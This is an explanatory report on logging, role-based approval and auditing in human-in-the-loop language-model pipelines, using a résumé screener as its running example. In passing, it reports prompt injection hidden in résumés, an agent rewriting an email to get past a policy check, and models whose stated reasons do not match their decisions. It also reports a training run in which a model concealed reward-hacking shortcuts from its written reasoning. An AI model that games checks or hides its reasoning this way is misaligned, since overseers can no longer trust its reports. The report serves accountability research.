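# Logging, role-based approval and fairness auditing in human-in-the-loop language-model pipelines

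## How a language-model pipeline with human approval works

A human-in-the-loop language-model pipeline is a sequence of steps in which a language model does part of the work and a person must approve certain results before they take effect. Banks have tried such pipelines for mortgage questions, hospitals for drafting visit notes, and employers for sorting job applications. A bad result can deprive someone of a loan or a job, so organisations that run these systems usually add safeguards. They keep records of what the system did, reserve certain approvals for people in certain roles, publish statements about the model and its data, and test whether the system treats groups of people unequally.

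A language model is a program that starts with a text, called the prompt, and builds an answer by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, given the text so far. In *LAAF*, which reviews 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model always returns something, whereas a database with no matching record returns nothing. The fluency of the answer does not show whether anything supports it. Deployed systems also change, because suppliers update their models after release and the organisations using them change the prompts and documents around the model, so the system an inspector tests one week may be different the next.

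### One application, step by step

An employer might want a backend software engineer with backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. This job comes from an experiment on résumé screening in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026). Suppose an applicant sends a résumé in March, gets a rejection email two days later, and complains in September that the decision was unfair.

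The pipeline begins when the file arrives and software extracts its text. Extraction can lose a column or scramble a table. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés. Roy and colleagues found that the risk of the model following these instructions fell from about 96% to below 6% when the résumé text was clearly separated from the employer's own instructions and explicit rules stated who may change what. Someone investigating the September complaint therefore needs both the original file and the text that reached the model.

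The pipeline then retrieves stored documents relevant to the task, here the job criteria, and inserts them into the prompt. It may fetch last year's criteria, or the current criteria may be badly chosen. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose somebody gave it or in assumptions nobody checked. An investigator who has only the model's output will miss these problems. The investigator also needs to know which version of the criteria the pipeline fetched, who wrote it, and why the employer thought those requirements mattered.

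Then the model scores the file and drafts a reason for the score. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening framework built on open-source models, gives the model a persona, an instruction, the evaluation criteria and a few example résumés, and the model returns a score and an explanation. Other designs compare applicants directly. With one prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the model receives two résumés, writes a justification of one or two sentences, and then answers "first" or "second" or abstains.

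The choice between these designs affects how well a model distinguishes stronger résumés from weaker ones. Roy and colleagues gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The average score MiniMax-M3 gave résumés for the backend job fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed evidence of three required qualifications. When they asked the same model only whether to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. Asking about each qualification separately did not reliably fix this. With three requirements removed, the share of cases in which the models flagged the missing evidence ranged from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). In side-by-side comparisons, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

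In the same experiment, surnames made no statistically significant difference overall, though single cases could look alarming. The same model scored a mid-level IT résumé 55 with a surname from India's protected castes and tribes and 78 without one. The researchers chose such pairs after seeing the scores, and outputs vary between runs, so one pair proves little about the model. But an applicant who complains has only one score, and to examine it an investigator needs the exact prompt, the model's version and settings, the raw output and, if the pipeline compared applicants, who else was in the comparison and in what order.

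The reviewer needs to check the drafted reason separately from the score. Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions and stated reasons often did not match, in some cases after a manipulation attempt that had left the decision unchanged. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model produced the score.

The pipeline then stops at an approval gate until an authorised person records a decision. This approver, here a recruiter, can accept, edit or reject the recommendation. The approval step fails if the recruiter clicks without reading. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this ceremonial review, as opposed to substantive review, in which the reviewer examines the evidence critically.

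A recruiter can also exceed their authority. Deciding that three years of Go programming counts as backend experience is a judgement about evidence, but approving an applicant who lacks the required SQL waives a rule, and an employer may reserve that power for an HR administrator. A waiver changes the decision but not the applicant's skills, so the record has to list the two separately. An investigator would want to know who made the decision, when, what was on the screen, what they changed and whether they had the authority to change it.

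Finally, the model sends the email through a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something. The email may go to the wrong address or contain text that changed after the recruiter approved it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that states "a person approves every external email". For one email, the system's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the mail gateway shows that the message went out. But the server that issues permissions has none covering that recipient and that attachment. Under the firm's policy, the click was not an approval, so the firm's statement is false. An employer can avoid relying on a log written by the software under investigation by having the mail system and the permission system keep their own records. No combination of records will show what the recruiter understood when clicking.

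A log that keeps only the final attempt can be misleading. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a system whose first email fails a policy check. The system rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the trace (the linked log entries for one run) contains only the second version, the email appears to have passed the first time, even though the system may have worked around the check. They report that existing tools often omit retries and approvals.

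Months after rejecting an applicant, an employer will probably still have the résumé and the rejection email. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that the details of the step between them tend to go missing, namely which rule somebody applied, to what material and with what limits. Brandes proposes that a reader with only the decision record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, tell how far to rely on it, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The second requirement is easy to overlook. "Rejected" might mean unqualified or only slightly weaker than the other applicants that week, and a recruiter who finds the word on file next year could easily assume the former.

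Timing also matters, because readers cannot tell whether an explanation that the employer writes in September is accurate or a rationalisation. A little evidence from outside hiring suggests that the missing step is a common fault. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked them.

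### Approval before release and approval while running

The recruiter's decision concerned one applicant. Months earlier, other people had made decisions that affected every applicant when they chose the model, accepted the test results and approved the prompt template, the reusable text into which the pipeline inserts each résumé. These are release-time approvals, which authorise a model, a dataset or a template for use. Run-time approvals authorise single actions while the system operates, such as sending a particular email to a particular person.

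Investigating a complaint about a single outcome often requires tracing it to a particular release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The complaint surfaces months after launch, and the bank must find out which model version was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the rollout and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

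Ojewale and colleagues would record three kinds of human decision in the same log as the technical events: approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control within a stated time or scope) and attestations (statements that, for example, the evaluation was complete). They would also give version numbers to prompts, document indexes and tool descriptions, and link each change to a person and a date.

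A release-time decision can change what a run-time approval means without the approver noticing. Roy and colleagues found that a cutoff score of 56 best matched Nemotron-3-Ultra's own shortlist-or-reject answers, while the best match for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 73. An employer that swapped the first model for the second and kept the old cutoff would start passing applicants whom the new model, asked directly, would tend to reject. The recruiter approving the results would see the same screen and the same kind of score, so the record of each run-time approval has to identify the release that was live at the time.

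Some approvals fall between the two. In Zhao's example, a person may approve several documents for one recipient in a single decision. A recruiter who approves a whole batch of rejections with one click is approving actions at run time, but the approval is closer in breadth to a release decision and follows much less testing.

### Who answers to whom

The provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, here the employer, uses it. Supply is often split between companies, with one training the underlying model and another building the screening product on top. No party sees the whole system, and Chaturvedi and colleagues list the material each can provide to answer questions about it. The model's developer has evaluation reports and a model card (a published statement of what the model is for, how it was tested and where it fails). The application's developer has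 logs and design notes, the deployer has its policies and its allocation of roles, and the recruiter has a record of sign-off.

Cobbe and colleagues draw attention to an easily forgotten group, the managers who decided to automate screening. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the organisation, checks the records and results against a stated rule. The applicant has usually seen only one email, although the process affects them most.

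Accountability is a relationship among these people. Much of this literature borrows its definition from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not follow every time, and they can include bad publicity as well as legal penalties. Bovens excludes mere transparency, because publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it.

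Accountability for the rejected application requires someone identifiable who must answer for it, someone entitled to question them, and possible consequences if the answer is poor. It also requires records, because the employer cannot explain the score if nobody kept the prompt. Some of these requirements are legal duties. For example, the EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

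### Which safeguard to rely on

People who agree on all of this still disagree about which safeguard to rely on most. Some put records first. Nian and colleagues hold that no such system can be accountable unless an outsider can reconstruct what it did from trustworthy evidence. Much of the technical work on audit trails follows from this view, including hash chains, which make later changes to a record detectable.

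Others put the human decision first. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) asks organisations to define significant checkpoints where a person must approve. On this view, the person who can be held accountable is the named person who could have refused approval.

Published statements are useful because they let outsiders question a system before it harms anyone, without needing the deployer's permission. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that model cards and dataset descriptions are among the most mature tools available. Their main objection is that such documents record what somebody intended, while the deployed system may have changed since.

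A fourth camp prefers to judge systems by their results. Roy and colleagues hold that an employer has to test the whole configured system, including its prompts and permissions, to establish that it is ready for use. Fairness audits similarly compare results across groups of applicants, for instance by calculating an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

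The newest position is that automated checks can replace much routine approval. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made such checks the default for most subscribers to its programming tool, Claude Code (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Previously the tool asked the user to approve each command. Now a second program, called a classifier, evaluates each action and blocks those it classes as potentially harmful. The reason, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, is that a person reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. This reasoning may not carry over from programming to hiring, since a rejected applicant may care a good deal about whether a person reviewed the application.

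Hardly anyone defends only one of these approaches. The differences appear when time and money are short. An employer that trusts human approval will slow the pipeline enough for recruiters to read the files, while one that trusts measured outcomes may let it run and check every month which applicants are getting through.

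## The case for a complete, tamper-evident record

Advocates of complete records start from the problem the bank faced with its mortgage chatbot. When a complaint arrives, an organisation often cannot say which version was live, what had changed or who authorised it. Ojewale and colleagues argue that existing tools each record only part of this information. Experiment trackers keep detailed settings and test scores because developers need them, but usually omit who approved a change and why. A model card describes a single release, and someone often compiles it by hand from internal notes. The researchers propose an audit trail, a time-ordered record that puts approvals and waivers beside the technical events they authorised and makes later tampering detectable.

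If approvals and deployments are recorded in one sequence with the same identifiers, an auditor can check whether an approval came before the deployment and covered that version of the model. A bank that keeps a signed approval in one folder and a deployment log in another may be unable to show either, even if both records are good.

### How the audit trail works

Ojewale and colleagues divide the work into three layers: capture, store and use. The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that engineers attach to their existing tools. An emitter writes an event when a training run starts, when a test finishes, or when someone changes the prompt template in the live system.

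Software cannot detect a human decision in this way, so a person has to enter it. The framework records approvals, waivers and attestations as separate types of event. Whoever enters the decision must name the person responsible, give the reason, identify exactly what the decision covers, list any limits (such as permitted countries or groups of users) and point to supporting documents. An email reading "looks good, go ahead" usually includes only the name.

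The store layer keeps events in an append-only sequence, so software can add entries but not edit old ones. An organisation can build it from a database with write-once settings or from ordinary files. If companies in a supply chain refuse to share their raw logs, a provider can publish a signed pointer to one of its entries, with a few harmless fields such as the model version. The deployer's auditor can then check that the entry exists and is unchanged without reading the confidential part.

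Auditors read the record through the use layer, where they can check that it is intact, retrieve every event for one model or deployment, and compare two releases. The system can also log who exported which evidence.

Every event has the same core fields:

- an event number, the time, the system, the actor and the type of event
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free-form field for details
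- fingerprints of this entry and the one before it, and optionally a signature

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from content. Regulators or industries can add sets of stricter requirements, which Ojewale and colleagues call profiles. A profile for high-risk systems might require an approval event before any event that marks a deployment as complete.

Their example of an invented bank shows how investigators would use these records. After a risk committee approved a supplier's model and a set of old customer-service transcripts, the bank trained the model further on the transcripts. It released the chatbot to some of its web and mobile customers, while loan officers kept formal authority over lending. When the complaint about the unsuitable mortgage arrives, investigators search for every event involving that deployment around the date of the conversation. Training and evaluation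 events record the data, the code version and the test results at sign-off. Rollout events show which customers could use the chatbot, configuration events show the template and settings in force that day, and approval and waiver events show who allowed this and on what conditions. The bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the basic facts from memory.

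A second invented case concerns a pattern across many people. A health system notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results, often in cases where the doctor had used an assistant to draft the visit note. Among other things, investigators need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with hardly any edits. They can find out only if the records are in a form that software can count.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the design is feasible. It is a proof of concept, and they say it is not a full governance platform. The library writes one event per line to a text file, plugs into common software for training and serving models, and has commands for entering the three types of human decision. Whoever deploys it must handle confidentiality. They argue that adopting it takes modest effort because little existing code has to change. They leave to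 future research how auditors would use such records and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

### What one run has to record

The core fields suit questions about releases better than questions about individuals, because none of them identifies a single run of the pipeline. For live requests, the library stores fingerprints of the request and the answer and, optionally, a short preview. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a copy of a prompt matches the original, but not to recover a prompt that nobody kept. Investigating the rejected software engineer's case requires more than these records, whatever an employer decides about privacy.

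The record must include both the full prompt and the version of its template. The full prompt shows what the model received about an applicant, and the template version shows which other applicants' prompts had the same wording. An employer that finds a fault in one case can then find the other affected cases.

The record must include the model name the software requested, the name of the version that produced the response, and the settings. The two names can differ when a supplier serves dated versions under one general name. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

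The log should record which version of a document each retrieved passage came from, because an investigator who has only the title will open the current text, which may have changed. For each tool call, it should include both the arguments, which show the model's request, and the result, which shows what the other software did. Without the mail server's reply, for example, nobody can tell whether the rejection was sent. The log should also keep the model's raw output, because the pipeline may use separate code to extract the score, and that code can extract the wrong number.

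The human decision is the easiest item to record badly. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) design approvals that software checks before acting. They object that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved or which version of the policy applied. They would store a snapshot of the evidence on the reviewer's screen, together with the version of the software that displayed it. Even then, nobody can recover evidence that the reviewer saw elsewhere, such as in an email from a colleague.

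Here is an invented trace for the résumé pipeline. Each entry would also include the run number, the live release number and two fingerprints.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 March, 10:02:11 | Text extracted | Original file and extracted text stored; file has two pages, text covers one |
| 2 | 9 March, 10:02:12 | Criteria retrieved | "Backend engineer", version 7; passages stored |
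| 3 | 9 March, 10:02:13 | Model called | Full prompt stored; template version 12; requested model "screener"; temperature 0.2 |
| 4 | 9 March, 10:02:19 | Output received | Answered by "screener-0218"; score 58; reason "no evidence of automated testing"; raw text stored |
| 5 | 11 March, 16:41:50 | Human decision | Reject; staff member 214, recruiter; screen showed score, reason and extracted text; no edits |
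| 6 | 11 March, 16:42:03 | Email tool called | Recipient and text stored; mail server accepted the message |

An investigator reading these entries in September would probably notice entry 1, which shows that the software lost a page of the résumé. The model then found no evidence of testing, and the recruiter saw only the shortened text. Without entry 1, the investigator would have a low score, a plausible reason for it and a recruiter who agreed.

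### A shared vocabulary for traces

Different suppliers' software would record this trace in different formats, which the investigator would have to translate. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces as it runs, is drafting standard names for generative AI. It calls each timed step in a trace a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the span for a model call to include the type of operation and the provider. It has separate fields for the requested and the responding model because these can differ. Its examples give "gpt-4" for the requested model and "gpt-4-0613" for the responding one. The provider field also needs care, since one company's interface may pass requests to another company's model.

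The vocabulary has grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version, including tool call details in version 1.38 and a span for retrieval in version 1.40. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the current draft also covers planning, memory operations and evaluation results. Wang's overview lists no standard event for human approval, so an employer would have to add entry 5 of the sample trace as a custom extension.

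The defaults suit monitoring better than auditing. Prompts, answers and system instructions (a developer's standing instructions to the model) are opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. An employer that switches on only the standard fields will learn how long each call took and how much text it used, but not what the model read about an applicant. Wang, whose company sells monitoring tools, considers this the better default because an organisation should decide who may see such text before collecting it. That seems right, but the employer still has to make that decision.

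Sampling is a related problem. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that can help software choose which traces to keep. A sample is enough to spot a slow server, but it doesn't help an applicant whose run was left out.

These conventions are not yet a stable standard. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang found on 21 August that the project had made no official release there and still labelled them "Development". Changes to the conventions matter more for an archive than for a dashboard. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for only the newer name would miss older records. An employer that adopts the conventions now should store their version number with each trace.

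### Making later changes detectable

So far the sample trace is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. In a dispute, the employer usually controls the store and has the most to gain from changing it. The usual first defence is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and on the previous entry's fingerprint, so a change to one entry affects every fingerprint after it.

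A toy version of the chain uses three-digit fingerprints and three numbers from the trace: the score (58), the recruiter's staff number (214) and the time of the email (1642). The chain starts from an agreed value, here 100. Multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the next number and keeping the last three digits gives each new fingerprint.

| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Fingerprint |
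| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 | 100 × 31 + 58 = 3158 | 158 |
| 2 | 214 | 158 × 31 + 214 = 5112 | 112 |
| 3 | 1642 | 112 × 31 + 1642 = 5114 | 114 |

Suppose the employer discovers that staff member 214 had no authority to reject anyone, and somebody changes the number in entry 2 to 307, which belongs to a manager who did. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 158 × 31 + 307 = 5205, so the fingerprint should be 205. The stored value is 112, which exposes the change. The forger could replace 112 with 205, but then entry 3's fingerprint of 114 would no longer match, because it was calculated from 112.

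Real systems use a much stronger calculation than the toy method, which would be easy to cheat because staff number 1214 also gives 112. The library by Ojewale and colleagues applies SHA-256, a standard method that produces a fingerprint of 256 binary digits, to each event together with the previous fingerprint. Finding a second text with the same SHA-256 fingerprint is considered infeasible. The first event uses the word "GENESIS" as its starting value. A checking program then repeats the calculations and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is.

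A chain on its own misses two kinds of tampering, however good the fingerprint is. One is deleting the end of the record. If someone removes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still fit together, and the auditor cannot tell that a third entry existed.

Someone who controls the whole store can also rewrite the chain. After changing 214 to 307, the forger recalculates entry 2 as 205 and entry 3 as 205 × 31 + 1642 = 7997, which gives 997. The new chain of 158, 205 and 997 passes every check. The calculation method is public, so this takes no special skill.

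Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain and check any signatures to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. This claim is too strong if nobody outside the organisation has a copy of the chain. Their design includes the two usual remedies as options for stronger deployments.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If the approval system signs each decision with a key that the database administrator does not have, the administrator cannot forge a staff member's decision. Signatures do not reveal the deletion of entries at the end of the record, because the remaining entries are still validly signed. They also add little if the same administrator holds the keys.

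The other remedy is outside anchoring, in which the employer regularly sends the latest fingerprint to a party it does not control, such as a public timestamping service. If it deposited 114 on the evening of 11 March, neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 997, nor the shortened one, which ends in 112, would match. An anchor protects only entries made before it, so an employer that anchors once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting. The auditor also has to get the deposited value from the outside service, since a forger could supply a false copy.

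Chaining, signing and anchoring the main trail do not help with an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. If the recruiter was logged in under a colleague's name, the chain will preserve the wrong name. The separate records of the mail and permission systems are therefore still useful.

### Replaying a run

An intact record lets an investigator go back over the run. Bindschaedler and colleagues define four ways of doing this, which differ in how much runs again:

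- **Playback** displays the stored trace and runs nothing. It would show what the recruiter had on the screen.
- **Tool-stub** replay runs the pipeline's steps again but substitutes the recorded results for any call to outside software. It would show whether the employer's own code still produces the same outcome from the same material.
- **Retrieval-stub** replay, despite its name, runs the document search live and substitutes recorded results for the other outside calls. It would show whether the search now finds different criteria.
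- **Live re-run** repeats everything against the services as they are now.

When someone checks a decision by re-running it live, the answer may differ for reasons unrelated to the original decision. The supplier may have updated the model, or the employer may have revised the criteria. Even with the same model and prompt, some randomness usually remains. Some services accept a seed, a number intended to make the random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

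An employer may have correctly reported an applicant's March score of 58 even if a live re-run in September gives 71. A second 58 would not be enough to show that the model scores this résumé consistently. Repeated runs would give a range of scores for the September system, which helps in deciding whether to keep using it but is only indirect evidence about March. Playback of the record is a better way to find out what happened in March.

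The evidence so far covers only playback. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on 271,035 public traces of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. Playback reproduced the recorded fingerprint in all 252,386 cases with a stored item, such as a translated passage; the rest were translations whose source data had no text to store. This tested storage but does not show that a reviewer's screen would look the same, and the study did not cover live re-runs.

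### Sequence, cause and the model's own account

Ojewale and colleagues accept that a trail gives the order of events without showing that one caused another. In the sample trace, the software lost a page of the résumé, and the model's output then cited missing evidence of testing. The lost page may not be why the applicant missed out on the interview, because it might have listed hobbies, or the complete résumé might also have fallen below the cutoff. To find out, the investigator would have to run the March model many times with and without the page, keeping everything else the same.

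The record makes this experiment possible because it specifies what "everything else" was. Somebody still has to run the experiment, and they can't if the supplier has withdrawn the March version of the model.

Across many cases, records can at least narrow the search for a cause. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a rule that let machine-translated passages skip human review if they were short, low-risk and passed automated checks. The rule roughly doubled the share of all decisions that differed from the human reviewers' actual decisions, from 5.3% to 10.6%. Each record included the rule that had settled the case, so the researchers could trace the increase to this one. In about 63% of the reviews it skipped, humans had decided differently from the rule.

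Explaining the disagreements was harder. The researchers searched for keywords in every skipped case where humans had decided differently, including those skipped for other reasons, but could put only 13.8% of them into a category such as clumsy wording or awkward order. They also did not test whether ordinary logs would have led to the same rule.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and the case for complete audit trails also rests largely on argument. That argument is still fairly strong, because an organisation that did not record which model version answered often cannot find out later.

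The trail does not show what caused a decision, so an investigator may turn to the reasons the model wrote. Entry 4 contains one, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which an employer may be able to log. However, Roy and colleagues found that résumé-screening models often gave reasons that did not match their decisions, so these reasons may mislead the investigator. Google has since published evidence that training can make written reasoning less informative.

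Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google tracked the model's shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

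Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away when it was getting worse. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests the pressure caused the change.

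This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages are weak evidence about a résumé screener. An employer's logs do not show how the provider trained the model, or whether similar pressure shaped what the model writes. Written reasoning is still worth keeping, because an investigator who finds a shortcut mentioned has something specific to test. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence. The rejected engineer's surname may have affected the score even if the reasoning never refers to it, and an investigator can test this by changing the surname and running the model again.

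## The case for approval by people in assigned roles

Advocates of human approval argue that before a pipeline does something hard to undo, a competent person with the authority to refuse should decide whether it goes ahead, because reviewing the records afterward may be too late. Complete records might show an employer in September why a software engineer's application failed in March, but by then someone else probably has the job, and reversing the rejection may help the applicant very little.

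How much approval an action needs depends on how bad and how lasting a mistake would be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* applies this reasoning to companies that want to test AI under relaxed state rules. The office is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer could do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. By the same reasoning, a pipeline could score résumés without approval, because a score alone changes nothing, but it should get approval before sending the email.

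Advocates also want the employer to decide in advance which role approves each kind of decision. An employer that picks an approver case by case can pick whoever is free, or whoever usually agrees. If the employer has already decided that only HR administrators can approve waivers, an auditor can check each waiver against that rule.

### Permissions that belong to jobs

Role-based access control is the usual way to enforce such a rule in software. An organisation grants permissions to jobs, then assigns people to those jobs. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) described the method when organisations mostly chose between two others. Under mandatory access control, which suited the military, security labels on users and files determine who may read what. Under discretionary access control, a file's owner typically decides who else may use it.

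Ferraiolo and Kuhn, of the US standards agency NIST, argued that many companies and civilian agencies were wrong to rely mainly on discretionary control. In the résumé pipeline, for example, an engineer who owns the prompt template file could let any colleague edit it, even though the wording affects every applicant and the engineer has no authority over hiring.

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defined the idea formally. Its basic model has one list that pairs people with roles, such as (staff member 214, recruiter), and another that pairs roles with permissions, such as (recruiter, reject an applicant). When people log in, they activate some or all of their roles for that session and may do whatever those roles permit. In symbols, person *u* may use permission *p* if *u* has an active role *r* such that (*u*, *r*) is on the first list and (*r*, *p*)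 is on the second. According to NIST, its own version of role-based access control became an American national standard on 11 February 2004.

An employer with 40 recruiters who each need six permissions would maintain 240 entries if it granted the permissions directly. With a recruiter role, it would maintain 46, made up of 40 role assignments and six permissions, and could remove a departing recruiter's access by deleting one assignment. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found that a role's permissions tend to change more slowly than the people assigned to it.

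They also require that finding out what a role may do be about as easy as finding out who holds it. Many supposedly role-based systems fail this test. An auditor investigating a waiver needs both answers, because a list of HR administrators doesn't show which other roles can grant waivers.

A role can represent competence, such as being a pharmacist, or authority, such as supervising a project. Sandhu and colleagues distinguish the two because someone may be competent to head several departments but be in charge of only one. An approval gate generally needs both. A senior engineer may understand the required SQL skills better than anyone in HR but have no authority to waive the requirement. An HR administrator with that authority may not be able to judge whether a course in a related language is an adequate substitute. Their model supports prerequisite roles, which let an employer give approval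 authority only to people who already hold a role that shows competence.

### Keeping proposer and approver apart

In most organisations the purchasing manager cannot also be the accounts payable manager, because one person in both jobs could order goods from an invented supplier and then pay the bill. Sandhu and colleagues call this separation of duties a "time-honored principle". Their model enforces it by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. They also recommend that the two roles not share the same powerful permission. Otherwise a purchasing manager might still be able to issue cheques without joining the accounts department.

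The rule can fail without the employer noticing. Senior roles often inherit the permissions of junior ones, so a project supervisor may be able to act as both programmer and tester even if the organisation has declared those roles incompatible. A person with two usernames can hold both roles without the software detecting it. Whoever configures the system can also set it up badly, and Sandhu and colleagues say that role-based access control cannot prevent this.

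A strict ban on holding both roles may also be unnecessary. Sandhu and colleagues accept that someone might be a programmer on one project and a tester on another. For the résumé pipeline, a sensible minimum is that nobody approves their own change, whatever roles they hold. Here is one possible division of powers for an invented employer.

| Action | Who proposes it | Who approves it | Reason for the split |
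| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the prompt | Engineer on the screening team | HR manager responsible for hiring rules, with test results from a second engineer | The wording affects every applicant |
| Admit a dataset | Data engineer | Data steward, who checks its origin and permitted uses | The engineer wants the data and may overlook restrictions |
| Release a new model version | Engineering lead | Release committee with members from HR and risk | Old cutoff scores may not suit the new model |
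| Reject an applicant | The pipeline, through its recommendation | Recruiter assigned to that job | The decision affects a person and is hard to reverse |
| Override a rule | Recruiter | HR administrator | The person who wants the exception should not grant it |
| Read the logs | Investigator, with a case number | Records officer; auditors have standing read-only access | The logs contain private data and evidence about staff |

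The last row follows an old practice. Sandhu and colleagues describe mainframe systems in which an operator could use every resource but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not use the resources, and an auditor could read the audit trail. The employer needs a similar split because an engineer who can alter both the pipeline and its logs could hide a mistake.

Approvals in the first three rows also need limits. When an organisation chooses a model, Ojewale and colleagues would record who started the project, who owns the live system, which uses the organisation intends and which it has excluded. In their hospital example, the clinical leadership and an informatics committee approve the note-drafting assistant only for adult primary care. Expanding it to other patients would therefore need another decision. Without the recorded limit, the expansion could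 look like a change to a technical setting.

A firm with two HR staff cannot fill all these roles. Sandhu and colleagues make an exception for the smallest organisations. Such a firm could instead have the other colleague, or someone outside the firm, approve each change. This gives weaker protection, since two people who share an office may be reluctant to refuse each other.

### What a meaningful approval needs

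An approval can be worthless even when the approver has the right role. In the sample trace, the recruiter was entitled to reject the software engineer but saw only half of the résumé. The screen should have shown the original file beside the extracted text, along with the criteria in force and any failed checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose specifying in advance, for every approval gate, the evidence the reviewer must see, the action the gate protects, the capability the reviewer needs and the decisions available.

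The recruiter needs enough time to use this evidence. A recruiter who must review 200 applications in four hours has 72 seconds for each, while an 800-word résumé takes more than three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design records times but sets no minimum for a review. An employer could use the recorded times to find gates where nobody could have read the material, but a long interval doesn't show that the recruiter read it, because they may have been doing something else. Whether approvers pay attention when they have enough time is a separate, empirical question.

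Reviewers should be able to edit an output as well as approve or reject it. If a proposed email gives the wrong reason for a correct decision, a recruiter who can only approve or reject it must either send a false statement or start again. Under deadline pressure, many would probably send the email.

An approval should also expire. Suppose the recruiter approves a rejection on Monday, the applicant sends a corrected résumé on Tuesday and the pipeline sends the rejection email on Wednesday. The approval was reasonable on Monday's evidence but no longer is. A time limit helps, and so does cancelling the approval whenever the evidence behind it changes. Once an approval has lapsed, the case should go back to a person, and the pipeline should not treat a lack of response as approval.

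Finally, a recruiter who is unsure needs to be able to refer the case to someone senior, because otherwise they tend to choose whichever answer takes less effort. Utah's medical trials offer a model. The tool must stop and pass a case to a person when it goes beyond what the tool may handle, and patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. Companies must treat these referrals as the tool working correctly, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by making fewer of them. An employer that rewards recruiters for clearing their queues gives them a reason to refer fewer cases.

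### Making the action depend on the approval

Role-based access control determines who may approve a rejection, but it does not ensure that they approve it before the email is sent. Sandhu and colleagues left such sequences of steps outside their model and suggested that other controls could be built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose one such control, which they call a guarded commit.

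Bindschaedler and colleagues use the example of a code change written by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using other software. The agent proposes changes to a program's source files, tests and configuration. A reviewer, Alice, examines the changes and the results of automated checks. If she approves, the software merges the changes into the main copy of the program. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the merge as irreversible, though they later acknowledge that code decisions are largely reversible. However, reversing a merge does not undo what faulty code did while it was running.

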